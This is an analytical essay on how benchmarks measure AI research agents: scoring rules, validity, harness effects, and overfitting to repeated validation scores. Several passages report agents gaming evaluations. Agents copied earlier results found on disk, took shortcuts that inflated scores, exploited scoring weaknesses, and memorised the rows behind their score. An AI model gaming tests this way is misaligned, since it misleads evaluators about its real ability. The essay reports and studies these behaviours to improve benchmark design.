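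A test of the whole loop doesn't show why an agent fails. To find out, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of the missing method and let it try again. It still fell short of the baselines, so they concluded that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than having them. The evidence is thin, because results varied enormously between runs and few runs included hints. But the researchers also found that in more than 20 runs on continual learning, the agents always proposed the same basic recipe under different names, which suggests that they were short of ideas as well.

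### Three measures of the process

Li and colleagues searched the record of each run for the causes of success and failure. They ran seven models three times on each of 36 AutoLab tasks, for a total of 756 runs. The agent had to save its code after each iteration, and an automatic scorer rated each saved version from 0 to 1. Fixed formulas then computed three measures from these scores and the log, without a language model as judge.

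Solution Framing is meant to capture whether the agent pursues good directions. It uses the best score so far at each saved version, up to the twentieth. If $\bar h$ is the average of that best-so-far score over a stretch of versions, then

$$C_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\bar h_{1-5} + \bar h_{6-10} + \bar h_{11-20}\right).$$

If a run stops early, its best score so far counts for the remaining versions. Suppose one agent reaches 0.6 on its first version and stops, so its Solution Framing score is 0.6. Another scores 0.1 for its first five versions, 0.5 for the next five and 0.9 for the last ten. The second agent ends with much better code, but its Solution Framing score is 0.5 because the measure rewards finding a good solution early.

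Execution measures whether the agent's changes work. A saved version scores 0 if it fails to run or gives wrong results. A working version scores 1 if there were no failed attempts to build the program beforehand, 0.85 after one failure, 0.70 after two, 0.60 after three, and 0.50 after four or more. The execution score is the average over all versions after the first.

Feedback Control has two parts. Retention is the final score divided by the highest score during the run, so an agent loses credit if it finds a good solution and then spoils it. Recovery looks at each setback, meaning a fall of more than 0.01 from one version to the next. The credit for a setback is

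$$q = \frac{\rho}{L} \times D,$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of the loss that the agent regains, $L$ is the number of versions it takes, and $D$ is a penalty for hidden trial and error. Feedback Control is the average of retention and recovery, or retention alone if the run had no setbacks.

Without the penalty, an agent could test ten repairs privately, save only the one that worked, and appear to have recovered in a single step. Li and colleagues therefore count how many different candidates the agent evaluated between one saved version and the next. The first candidate does not reduce the credit, but additional ones do, on the same scale as failed builds, from 0.85 down to 0.50.

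Suppose an agent's scores are 0.70, 0.50, 0.60 and finally 0.70. It recovers the whole drop in two steps, so $\rho/L$ is 0.5. If it tested three candidates before the first of those steps and one before the second, $D$ is the average of 0.70 and 1, or 0.85, and the recovery credit is 0.425. Retention is 1, so Feedback Control is 0.71. Without the two extra tests, it would have been 0.75.

The penalty is therefore mild. It applies to private testing only while an agent is recovering from a setback, and it can lower a run's Feedback Control by at most 0.25. It is debatable whether the extra tests are a fault, since a careful researcher might well check three repairs before committing to one.

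A bigger problem is that an agent with no setbacks gets full marks for keeping its best result, even if it hardly tried anything. This matters for the study's best-known comparison, between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had nearly equal final scores:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution Framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
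| Feedback Control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Scored versions per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Recovery credit after a setback | 61% | 32% |

The two models clearly work differently. Gemini's first version scored 84% of its eventual best, while GPT-5.5 started at 45% of its own best and improved over many versions. Gemini led in Feedback Control, but it saved so few versions that it had little chance to suffer a setback, and it recovered less well than GPT-5.5 when it did. Its lead therefore doesn't show that it used feedback better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but they say the measures are reproducible proxies that readers should consider together with the number of versions and the other details of the run.

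They also asked whether the solutions were new. They took the best of each model's three runs on each task, 252 solutions in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories. People then checked every solution that Opus had labeled novel and confirmed three. In one, an agent predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things in the picture were moving. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined known techniques, and 16 exploited weaknesses in the scoring. Because people checked only the solutions labeled novel, they could remove false positives but not find novel solutions that Opus had put in other categories. Three is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though Opus would have to have missed many novel solutions to change the finding that they were rare. Li and colleagues limit that finding to optimization tasks like these and don't extend it to open-ended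 science.

### Tangled skills, disagreeing judges and leaked answers

The skills behind Li and colleagues' measures overlap. If an agent implements an excellent idea badly, the bad code lowers its score for Solution Framing as well as Execution. Tests of language models in general have the same problem. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) note that a model may fail a reasoning task because of its reasoning, its memory or attention, or the way it coordinates them. They call such scores "descriptive but not diagnostic". To find the cause, a designer has to change one thing and hold the rest fixed, as Garikaparthi and colleagues tried to do with their hints.

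Judges are another source of error wherever a program can't decide what counts as success. Lin and colleagues had two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, give 9,874 verdicts on the same checklist items. The models agreed 92.8% of the time, but both passed most items and would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.717. In nearly all the disagreements, DeepSeek failed an item that Qwen passed, and DeepSeek failed about 50% more items overall. An agent's strict score could therefore depend heavily on the judge. Lin and colleagues point out that the ranking of the agents barely changed, which is enough for comparing models. But measuring how often an agent completes a researcher's request would require human verdicts, which they describe as the next step.

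Designers can avoid some of these arguments by using published research, where the right answer is known, but that answer may be in a model's training data. Kon and colleagues remove the relevant scripts and check the log for agents that open the paper, but neither step helps if the model learned the answer in training. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers that probably appeared after their models' training data ended, limited web searches to material from before October 2024, and blocked 160 web addresses. These precautions made sense for GPT-5 but do much less for a model trained on text from 2025 or later. Lin and colleagues instead use unpublished projects, and Wu and colleagues use made-up functions. Both choices reduce the chance that the answer was in the training data. However, an unpublished project has no established result to compare the agent's work with, and a made-up function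 has an exact answer but is further from real research.

### What evidence would a claimed skill need?

Psychologists faced a similar problem with intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly either. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies their standards to AI agents and distinguishes three kinds of evidence. Content validity means the test covers the whole skill, not just the parts that are easy to measure. Criterion validity means scores agree with an outside sign of the skill, such as later success at real work. For the third kind, scores should correlate with tests of related abilities (convergent evidence) but not with tests of unrelated ones (discriminant evidence).

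*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half of the benchmarks relied on a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition, and slightly less than half gave no argument or evidence that they measured it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) sets a higher standard by requiring a testable theory of how an ability relates to other abilities and to things that people can observe, called a nomological network. On this view, a designer who claims to measure "experiment design" should first say what else a good experiment designer ought to be able to do.

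A benchmark for agents must also ensure that they can't earn the score without the intended skill. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) calls this protocol validity. An audit of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks found agents using shortcuts, which raised scores by between 0.45 and 1.00 in paired comparisons. Garikaparthi and colleagues encountered the problem while building ResearchGym. An agent that could not generate some data searched the disk and copied results from earlier runs, so they isolated the workspaces before the final experiments.

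BBQ-Bench is a good case to check against these standards because Wu and colleagues make a clear claim and are open about its limits. They say the benchmark measures skill in finding patterns, forming hypotheses and designing useful experiments.

It covers a narrow part of the last skill. Much of experimental design consists of dealing with inexact answers, queries that break halfway through, and interference from outside factors, none of which occur with these functions.

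As convergent evidence, Wu and colleagues report that BBQ-Bench scores are strongly related to scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science. This supports the claim that BBQ-Bench measures reasoning, but it complicates the claim about experiments, because GPQA Diamond doesn't involve any. General ability might explain both scores. Wu and colleagues reply that each benchmark also tests many skills that the other doesn't, but with only ten models it is hard to tell.

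They offer no evidence that scores track research performance and concede that scores may have "only a weak correlation with doing actual research". The protocol also lets models get clues to the rule from the test inputs. GPT-5.1 was pursuing a wrong idea about repeated letters when it saw the test inputs, noticed that many contained "ab", and switched to the correct rule. Wu and colleagues suggest having models state the rule in words or code instead, which would fix this.

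Two further experiments would help more. One is to check whether BBQ-Bench scores predict success on real projects better than GPQA scores do. The other is to give a weak model the queries that a strong model chose. If choosing experiments is a separate skill, the weak model should do better with those queries than with its own. Even good results might not settle the question, because different checks can conflict. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that structural and predictive tests of validity disagreed about economic benchmarks.

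Wu and colleagues defend the simplicity as deliberate. They argue that abstract functions test reasoning without requiring knowledge of any one field, and that designers can add noise or harder rules later. This is a fair defence of BBQ-Bench as a test of one component of research skill, but it doesn't justify their suggestion that rising scores mean "research skills overall" are rising sharply.

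### Who chooses the problem?

Designers most often leave out the skill of choosing what to work on. Kon and colleagues give the agent a research question, and they acknowledge that their tasks omit finding gaps in the literature and coming up with questions. ARE-bench's list of research work includes proposing questions and judging whether they are new, but each task begins with a request from a researcher who has already decided what the project needs next. The 75 tasks also cover only 150 of the 207 kinds of work on the list.

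When selecting tasks, Garikaparthi and colleagues kept only papers with public code, an objective score and modest hardware needs, and they excluded theory and analysis. Lin and colleagues dropped requests when they couldn't check from the record whether the work was complete. Both had good reasons. Garikaparthi and colleagues argue that judging theoretical work takes experts and is hard to do at scale, and Lin and colleagues say that their scores describe the released tasks and are not a universal measure of scientific ability. But neither selection method would admit a problem whose value becomes clear only years later, so an agent that is good at finding such problems would get no credit for it.

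## Should a benchmark reward iteration?

A benchmark designer has to decide how much credit to give for late improvement. Suppose one agent writes a good program in ten minutes and never improves it, while another starts badly but has a better program by evening. Bespoke Labs argues that tests with only one or a few attempts don't measure the second agent's strength, since an agent that starts behind may overtake by using feedback better. Xu and colleagues add that a long run requires skills that a single attempt doesn't, such as managing time and computation and coping with noisy results.

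The agents with the best first attempts are not reliably the best at improving. *EvaLearn*, which has models solve problems in sequence, reports that models with stronger static abilities had no clear advantage in learning from experience. When van Dijk and Vrkic (2026), in *SciDesignBench*, compared models on design tasks from 14 scientific fields, the best model at designing from scratch was not the best at improving a given design. A long test can therefore measure an ability to improve that a cheaper one-shot test would miss. It is less clear whether a long test measures only that ability.

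### What else a long run measures

An agent's score on a long run depends heavily on how much hardware and time it gets. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested a research agent on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and ranked its entries against the human ones. The agent placed at the 41st percentile on average with one graphics chip and three hours, and at the 76th with eight chips and 72 hours, using the same underlying model.

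The harness can matter even more. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI competitions, describes an extreme case in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small puzzle games. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while looking at three other games. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

Designers can reply that they give every agent the same hours and the same harness. To check whether its choice of harness affected the ranking, Bespoke Labs ran two models in three harnesses on five tasks. The same model did better overall in all three. This is only mildly reassuring, because with two models the ranking could have stayed the same by chance. Designers also have to choose how many hours to allow, and an agent that leads after three hours may trail after twenty.

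Persistence is harder to separate from ability. Xu and colleagues found that some otherwise strong models stopped after little exploration, while others used up their time without producing a valid solution. They count both as failures of research ability, and a scientist who gives up early or misses every deadline is indeed a worse scientist. But a harness that restarts an agent whenever it stops would fix much of the early stopping, and no rule that simple can supply good ideas. A low score could reflect a lack of persistence or a lack of good ideas.

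A benchmark that rewards iteration may also undervalue a strong first attempt. If it scored agents by how much they improved on their own first attempt, an agent that began near the best possible solution would score very poorly. Most benchmarks avoid this by measuring every agent against the same starting program, but a final score still gives no credit for reaching the answer early. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) warns against treating long runs as better in themselves. In the paper's comparison, OpenAI's coding agent Codex used far fewer steps than the other systems and remained highly competitive. In the higher-scoring runs of another system, the agent seemed to reach a useful implementation earlier and spend more of the remaining steps checking it.

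The best answer to this objection is that a benchmark can reward the results of iteration without rewarding the number of trials. How well it does this depends on the scoring rule.

### Three agents, ten hours

Suppose three imaginary agents produce solutions that score between 0 and 1. Agent A scores 0.6 on its first attempt and stays at 0.6. Agent B scores 0.2 for two hours and then 0.8. Agent C scores 0.1 for nine hours and then 0.9.

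The first-attempt score counts only the first solution an agent submits. The final score counts the solution the agent has when time runs out. Time to a threshold is how long the agent takes to reach a chosen score. The time-averaged score is the average of the agent's scores during the run, each weighted by how long the agent held it.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt score | **0.6** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
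| Final score | 0.6 | 0.8 | **0.9** |
| Time-averaged score | 0.60 | **0.68** | 0.18 |
| Time to reach 0.5 | **at once** | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| Time to reach 0.7 | never | **2 hours** | 9 hours |
| Time to reach 0.85 | never | never | **9 hours** |

Each agent wins under some scoring rule, even though the runs are the same. A designer who scores by threshold can pick the winner by moving the threshold.

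Bespoke Labs uses the time average as its main measure and calls it the area under the AutoResearch curve, or AUARC:

$$\text{AUARC} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,\Delta t_i}{T}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward the agent held during interval i, $\Delta t_i$ is the length of that interval and T is the total time. For agent B this gives (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8) / 10 = 0.68. The reward comes from the hidden test, but the validation score determines which submission counts as the agent's best so far, so the reward falls if a new submission scores higher on validation but lower on the hidden test.

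The time average depends less on one arbitrary deadline than the final score does. If the run had ended a minute before C's breakthrough, C would have ranked last instead of first on final score, but its time average would have barely changed. The length of the run still affects rankings by time average, though. A leads B for the first six hours, and B leads afterwards. If the agents kept their last scores indefinitely, C would pass A after 24 hours and B after 60. Bespoke Labs saw a similar reversal, with GPT-6 Astra ahead for roughly three hours and Claude Fable 5.1 narrowly ahead on time average by hour 22.

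The right rule depends on what the user wants. A time average suits someone who benefits from each version as soon as it exists, such as a company that runs the program while the agent is still working on it. A team that only wants the best result by Friday doesn't benefit from an early lead and should prefer C.

Thresholds suit people who know what result they need and pay for each experiment. *LABO* (2026), a method for choosing laboratory experiments, counts the iterations needed to reach 90% of the final optimum. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) sets the target at the score its own system reaches with a fixed number of experiments, then compares that number with how many its rivals need. On a set of chemistry tasks, a language model working alone needed about six times as many. The compute multiplier in TasteVal is a similar measure for computation. The target has to be the same for every agent,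 because an agent that never improves, like Agent A, reaches 90% of its own final score immediately.

Best-of-k takes the highest score from k separate runs, so it rewards variation between runs. Xu and colleagues run each task three times and report both the average and the best. If a fourth agent, D, scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, its average is 0.37, well below the 0.6 that A scores on every run, but D wins on best-of-3.

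### How much is each improvement worth?

All of these rules need scores on a common scale, but one task measures seconds and another measures accuracy. In AutoLab, when the goal is to make something faster or smaller, Xu and colleagues convert the measurement with a logarithm:

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log(m_B/m)}{\log(m_B/m_R)}$$

Here m is the agent's result, $m_B$ is the starting program's result and $m_R$ is the result of a reference solution written by a person. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. The starting program scores 0 and the human reference scores 0.5. To score 1, an agent must achieve the square of the reference's improvement. If the starting program takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 10, the reference is ten times faster, so the agent must be a hundred times faster and finish in one second.

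The logarithm affects how much an agent gains by iterating. In this example, cutting the time from 100 seconds to 50 earns 0.15, and so does cutting it from 20 to 10. On a linear scale from the starting program to the reference, the first cut would earn 0.56 and the second 0.11. An agent could then get most of its points from one obvious fix and have little reason to continue.

The upper anchor is somewhat arbitrary. Xu and colleagues describe scores near 1 as close to the practical optimum, but the formula doesn't depend on what is physically possible. A fourfold speed-up earns full marks if the human reference was twice as fast as the starting program, but full marks require a millionfold speed-up if the human reference was a thousand times as fast.

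For measures with natural limits, AutoLab uses a straight line, with the starting program at 0 and the reference at 1. Matching the human therefore scores 1 on these tasks and 0.5 on the others, and beating the human on a straight-line task adds nothing to the score. Bespoke Labs typically puts its reference at 0.5 on every task. If the starting reward is 0 and an agent makes u times the reference's progress, the reward is u/(1 + u). Progress equal to the reference earns 0.5, twice as much earns 0.67 and three times as much earns 0.75, so each further improvement of the same size raises the reward by a smaller amount.

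### Rules that charge for trials

None of these formulas penalizes an agent for making a thousand attempts, provided that it makes them quickly. ARC-AGI-3 does. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, with no instructions and no stated goal, and has to work out the rules by acting. If the agent takes a actions to complete a level and a fairly good human takes h, the agent scores

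$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. One that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 scores 1%, though in practice it would get nothing, because the Foundation stops agents at five times the human median to save money. The formula caps the ratio of human actions to agent actions, which limits the benefit of a lucky shortcut. The paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, but the formula squares the ratio after capping it, so the maximum is about 132%. A further cap stops very efficient play on early levels from making up for levels the agent never completed.

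The Foundation wants to penalize brute force because it regards a system that blindly tries many options as less intelligent than one that quickly builds a model of its surroundings and uses that model to plan. It squared the ratio because, under a plain ratio, an agent that needed twice as many actions would still get half the credit.

Under this rule, an agent can explore as much as the human players did and still get full marks, since they also had to press buttons to discover what the buttons did. The agent loses marks for trials beyond what a capable person needed, whatever the reason for them. Ten extra moves made to confirm a theory therefore lower the score as much as ten careless ones.

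*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score counts only actions in the game, not the reasoning or code an agent runs between them. An agent therefore benefits from testing its plans in its own simulation before acting. Counting only actions makes sense for a chemistry laboratory, where a synthesis costs far more than an hour of reasoning, but it makes less sense in machine learning, where reasoning and training both use computation. An agent there could spend twenty dollars on reasoning to avoid a ten-cent experiment.

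*LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) penalizes trials less heavily. It tested twelve language models on 55 optimization tasks, with up to 30 iterations per task. Its trajectory measure is the area under the curve of the best result so far, which is like Bespoke Labs' time average but with iterations instead of hours on the horizontal axis.

Suppose two models start at 0.3 and both reach 0.9, one on its 7th iteration and the other on its 15th. Their final scores are equal, but averaged over the 30 iterations, the faster model scores 0.78 and the slower one 0.62. The curve tracks each model's best score so far, so a model can try risky experiments without lowering it, but each failure uses up an iteration in which the model could have improved. Once a model has found the best design, further trials don't lower its score.

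The choice between final and trajectory scores changed the winner on 25 of the 55 tasks. Because the benchmark compared twelve models, some of those wins were probably so narrow that any change in scoring would have reversed them. Still, the choice of score would often have changed which model someone picked for laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues also compare each model with GP-UCB, a standard statistical method that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each experiment's predicted result and picks the experiment with the highest total. This comparison helps readers interpret a trajectory score, because a model that scores below GP-UCB is searching less efficiently than a general-purpose formula.

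### How repeated scoring misleads

Agents that iterate toward a visible score may learn to raise the score rather than solve the problem. This can happen without cheating, and it can go well beyond keeping whichever of a hundred equally good programs scored highest by chance.

Suppose a validation set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An agent that knows nothing about the subject submits 100 lists of random answers and sees the score of each. The best list gets about 54% right. The agent can do better by first reversing the answers in every list that scored below half, which makes all 100 lists slightly better than chance on these questions. It then answers each question by majority vote and gets about 60% right. With 400 lists, the best list gets about 55% and the vote about 69%. The agent would still get about half right on new questions.

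The theory of adaptive data analysis explains the difference. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start with k solutions that the agent chose before seeing any scores. If the validation set has n examples and scores run from 0 to 1, the probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Because the exponential shrinks so quickly, the likely error grows very slowly with the number of solutions, as the square root of log k. This bound no longer applies once the agent uses earlier scores to choose later solutions, as it did when it built the majority vote. The error on an ordinary leaderboard can then grow as the square root of k.

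Scientists had the same problem long before research agents existed. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes an analyst who picks the promising variables from a data set and then tests them on the same data as if they had been chosen in advance. The results are misleading because the test doesn't account for the other analyses the analyst could have chosen. A research agent has even more freedom. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) notes that an agent can change its hypotheses, code and data in response to one validation signal.

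One remedy is to give the agent less feedback. Blum and Hardt's Ladder releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The coin-flipping agent would then rarely learn which lists to reverse. The worst-case error becomes proportional to $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$, so an agent gains very little from thousands of extra submissions.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and tell the agent only whether each model improved on its best so far. The agent's final choice can then depend on the validation data only through this sequence of yes-or-no answers. If seven of 50 submissions are improvements, about 14 million sequences are possible, but the error bound depends on the logarithm of that number. With 5,000 validation examples, Bertran and colleagues can guarantee with 95% confidence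 that the validation accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy at all seven improvements.

On all eight datasets, agents that received only one-bit answers ("better" or "not better") did at least as well on unseen data as agents that saw full scores. The approaches they were choosing between probably differed enough that one-bit answers were sufficient.

### How much do agents overfit in practice?

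Iterating against the same score usually causes much less overfitting than theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although people had submitted repeatedly to the public leaderboard. Bertran and colleagues found the same with agents that could see full validation scores, including some that ran for several hundred iterations.

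Their explanation is that good solutions are simple to describe. They had a model summarise an agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens, then gave the summary to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation data. The fresh agent matched the first agent to within 5% at 38 of the 41 points where the first had improved. A summary that short can't carry many accidental details of the validation set.

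In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and deliberately broke the textbook rule against using test scores to choose settings such as the learning rate. This gave a real advantage, but on the three benchmarks they describe most fully, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model type and benchmark. The ranking of models barely changed when all of them were tuned this way.

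This is the best reply to the worry about overfitting, but research agents differ from these models in two ways. Fregonara and colleagues drew 30 sets of settings at random for each run, so no trial depended on an earlier score, whereas an agent can use earlier scores to choose its next trial. An agent can also rewrite the whole program, which gives it more scope for memorising answers than changing settings does. And rankings stay the same only if every competitor overfits to a similar degree.

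*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes two agents that worked in the same loop on recordings of Quran recitation. One kept its solution general even when that lowered its score, while the other memorised the rows that determined its score. The memorising agent looked decisively better. When the researchers added a held-out set and told the agents about it, the memorising stopped and the apparent lead disappeared, leaving a smaller difference in how well the solutions handled rare events.

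Agents' access to validation data and their instructions also affect overfitting. Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation examples, told them to maximize the validation score at all costs, and for several tasks made overfitting easier in other ways. For 38 of the agents' 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. A fresh agent given a short summary failed to reproduce the validation result in each of these 38 cases, but in only six of the other 64. This suggests that benchmark designers could use such reproduction attempts to check for overfitting, though subtler cases might be harder to catch.

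The usual protection is a hidden test. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use three hidden sets, one to guide the search, another to choose the final solution and a third to grade it. When agents calculated their own validation scores instead, their average percentile was 57 after 24 hours and 56 after 72 hours. With the hidden evaluation, it rose from 72 to 76 over the same period. But choosing the final solution with the search set worked almost as well as using the separate selection set. The researchers concluded that earlier agents had mostly been misled by inconsistent scoring, including lucky splits of the data and bugs that produced perfect scores, rather than by memorising the data.

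Scoring an agent on a hidden test doesn't recover the hours the agent spent fitting the validation set. The test is also effectively hidden only if developers don't tune their agents to its scores. If a laboratory tries fifty harnesses on a benchmark and publishes the best hidden test score, it has used the hidden test as a validation set.

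## Do agents that iterate more get better results?

In June 2026, Xu and colleagues reported results for 17 models on AutoLab's 36 tasks. They concluded that an agent's persistence in measuring, editing and measuring again predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt did.

Their main example is a two-hour task about attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word of a text to the others. The agent starts with a C program that takes about 750 milliseconds and has to make it faster on a single processor thread, without storing the full table of 4,096 by 4,096 word pairs. The human reference solution takes 100 milliseconds. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds in 44 iterations, which took about 40 minutes. Each iteration cut the running time by about 8% on average. At that pace, an agent that stopped after ten iterations would have finished at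 about 320 milliseconds, far slower than the human reference.

The other models fell short in different ways. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 got stuck at 50 to 80 milliseconds. Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and stopped soon afterwards, so more persistence might have helped it. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent most of its time reasoning between commands and ran out of time, so its final version was not its best. Qwen 3.6 Plus made an error of judgement, discarding a better version than the one it submitted because it wrongly decided that the better one broke the rules.

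Across models, average scores rose with the average number of steps and the average running time. Opus 4.6 scored highest (0.68) and took many more steps than most of the others. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro came second (0.50) with a median of only 12 steps per run, compared with 57 for Opus.

This correlation can't show that persistence causes success, because a stronger model may both persist longer and choose better edits. Success may also cause persistence, since an agent whose last three edits all saved time has good reason to try a fourth, while one that has run out of ideas may sensibly stop.

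Xu and colleagues read all 302 runs that scored zero among the 11 main models, about a quarter of those models' runs. They found that on the tasks that involve programming graphics chips, DeepSeek V4 Pro timed out after fewer than ten actions in 9 of 12 runs because it was stuck in long chains of reasoning. These runs strengthen the correlation between steps and scores, but the underlying problem was how the model used its time. Making the same model iterate more or less would give better evidence of whether iteration improves results.

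### The same model with more attempts

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison on 20 tasks from machine-learning papers. The agent gets a problem, a dataset and a measure of success, but no starting code. The researchers ran six older or smaller models in up to three harnesses. The one-shot harness lets the agent draft a single solution. The greedy harness lets it write several drafts, repair the broken ones and keep improving the best, for up to 24 hours. The third harness, based on ReAct, has the agent alternate between reasoning and acting in one continuous sequence.

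Greedy agents generally came closer to the best human results than one-shot agents. The gaps were sizeable for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and for CWM, a coding model from Meta. Two open models from OpenAI, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, performed about equally well in the greedy harness. Lupidi and colleagues take this as a sign that extra search made up for the smaller model's size. ReAct, which also allows iteration, did better than greedy search with CWM but worse with GPT-4o.

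Some of iterative agents' advantage over one-shot agents probably comes from fixing bugs. Only 59% of all runs produced a valid solution, and the others counted as zero. Suppose every working program scores 0.5, but 40% of first drafts crash. An agent with one attempt would average 0.30, while one that can repair its crashes could average up to 0.50, even if its ideas are no better. Repairing code is a useful research skill, but this gain is weak evidence that the agent learned anything from its experiments.

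The best runs did more than repair code. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, an agent trained two language models separately, then trained a small third model to combine their predictions. It reached 93.1% accuracy, against 90.5% for the published human result. Only about 1.6% of the results beat the human one, and most of those came from greedy search.

Xu and colleagues also tested the same four models in three different harnesses, on 25 AutoLab tasks. One harness was a version of mini-swe-agent whose new prompt told the agent to keep optimizing and not to submit its first working solution. Compared with the standard harness, this raised MiMo V2.5's average score by 0.20 and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 0.13, while GPT-5.4's fell by 0.03. In a lightweight harness called pi-mono, GPT-5.4 scored 0.50 and the other three models scored between 0.21 and 0.27.

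Xu and colleagues conclude that an iterative harness lets weaker models reach by trial and error what a strong reasoner would find in one pass. The fourth model, Kimi K2.6, doesn't fully fit this conclusion. Judging by its scores in the two task categories involved, it averaged about 0.50 in the standard harness, the best of the four. It scored 0.64 in the iterative harness, a gain similar to DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The models that gained were weak in pi-mono, but not all of them were weak in the standard harness.

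GPT-5.4's result also casts some doubt on the claim about persistence. Xu and colleagues attribute its low overall ranking mainly to stopping too early, but a prompt telling it to continue did not help. The model may not have followed the instruction, or the extra iterations may have been of little use. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of encouraging iteration, because the harnesses differ in other ways. Kimi runs cost more in the iterative harness, averaging $2.05 compared with $0.40 in pi-mono.

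### Long runs and many submissions

AutoResearchExam, which Bespoke Labs published in September 2026, gives newer models 24 hours on each of 29 tasks. Agents may submit as often as they like and see a validation score each time. Their average results on the hidden test kept improving throughout the 24 hours. For Muse Spark 1.3, the model with the most late improvement, about 79% of runs still improved after 12 hours.

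Late improvements can be very small, however. On 22 of the tasks, Muse's average score rose from 0.403 after its first 200 turns (exchanges between the model and the harness) to 0.449 after the full run, while Claude Opus 5's rose from 0.441 to 0.592. A model that is still improving late in a run may have started poorly, or it may be making very small gains.

Models that submitted more often did not score higher. The correlation between a model's average number of submissions and its time-averaged score was −0.26. Bespoke Labs concludes that submitting more is not enough and that the quality of each step matters. That is plausible, but nine models are too few to measure the correlation well. A 95% interval would run from about −0.8 to +0.5, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction.

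Submission counts can also understate how many trials an agent ran, because Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes tested several variants on their own validation data before submitting one. The weak correlation is therefore evidence against submitting constantly, but not against experimenting a lot.

The same problem affects Bespoke Labs' analysis of what agents did between submissions. Bespoke Labs used a language model to classify 200 rounds from each research model, counting a round as tuning if the agent only adjusted the settings of an existing method. Tuning made up 7.0% of rounds for Fable 5.1, 7.5% for Opus 5, 27.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 47.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other four models fell between 17% and 36%. If Fable and Opus tuned their programs before submitting, much of that work would not appear as a separate round, so their low shares don't necessarily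 mean that they did well by looking for new methods instead of adjusting old ones. Bespoke Labs says that its data don't establish that less tuning caused the better results.

In a further experiment, Bespoke Labs tested how much of what an agent gains in a long run can be passed on in words. It condensed the insights from earlier runs into a one-sentence hint and gave the hint to a model at the start of a 200-turn run.

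| Average score on 22 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 turns, no hint | 0.441 | 0.403 |
| 200 turns, with the hint | 0.547 | 0.447 |
| Full run, no hint | 0.592 | 0.449 |

With the hint, Opus made about 70% of the improvement that otherwise took it the rest of the long run, and Muse made nearly all of its much smaller improvement. Bertran and colleagues found something similar when they gave a fresh agent a very short summary of an earlier agent's strategy. In both cases, much of the value of a long search came from a simple idea that another run could use immediately.

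This suggests that many trials served to find or confirm a good direction, and that an agent that started with the right idea could have skipped a lot of them. It doesn't show that the long runs were unnecessary, because the hint came from them. The part of Opus's improvement that the hint didn't supply may have come from details that don't fit in a sentence, or from having more time to get the program right.

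### Different ways to spend a hundred trials

In FML-bench, from May 2026, Zou and colleagues compared six strategies for choosing what to try next. They ran each strategy three times on each of the 18 tasks, for a total of 324 runs. All runs used GPT-5.4, with 100 steps per run. The score is the improvement over the starting program as a share of the measure's full range, so raising accuracy from 50% to 60% would score 0.10.

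The simplest strategy was greedy search, which keeps an edit only if it improves the validation score, as Karpathy's autoresearch does. It scored 0.192 on average. The best of the more complex strategies, The AI Scientist v2, scored 0.193. It grows a tree of solutions, usually works on the best-scoring one, and records what succeeded and failed in a journal.

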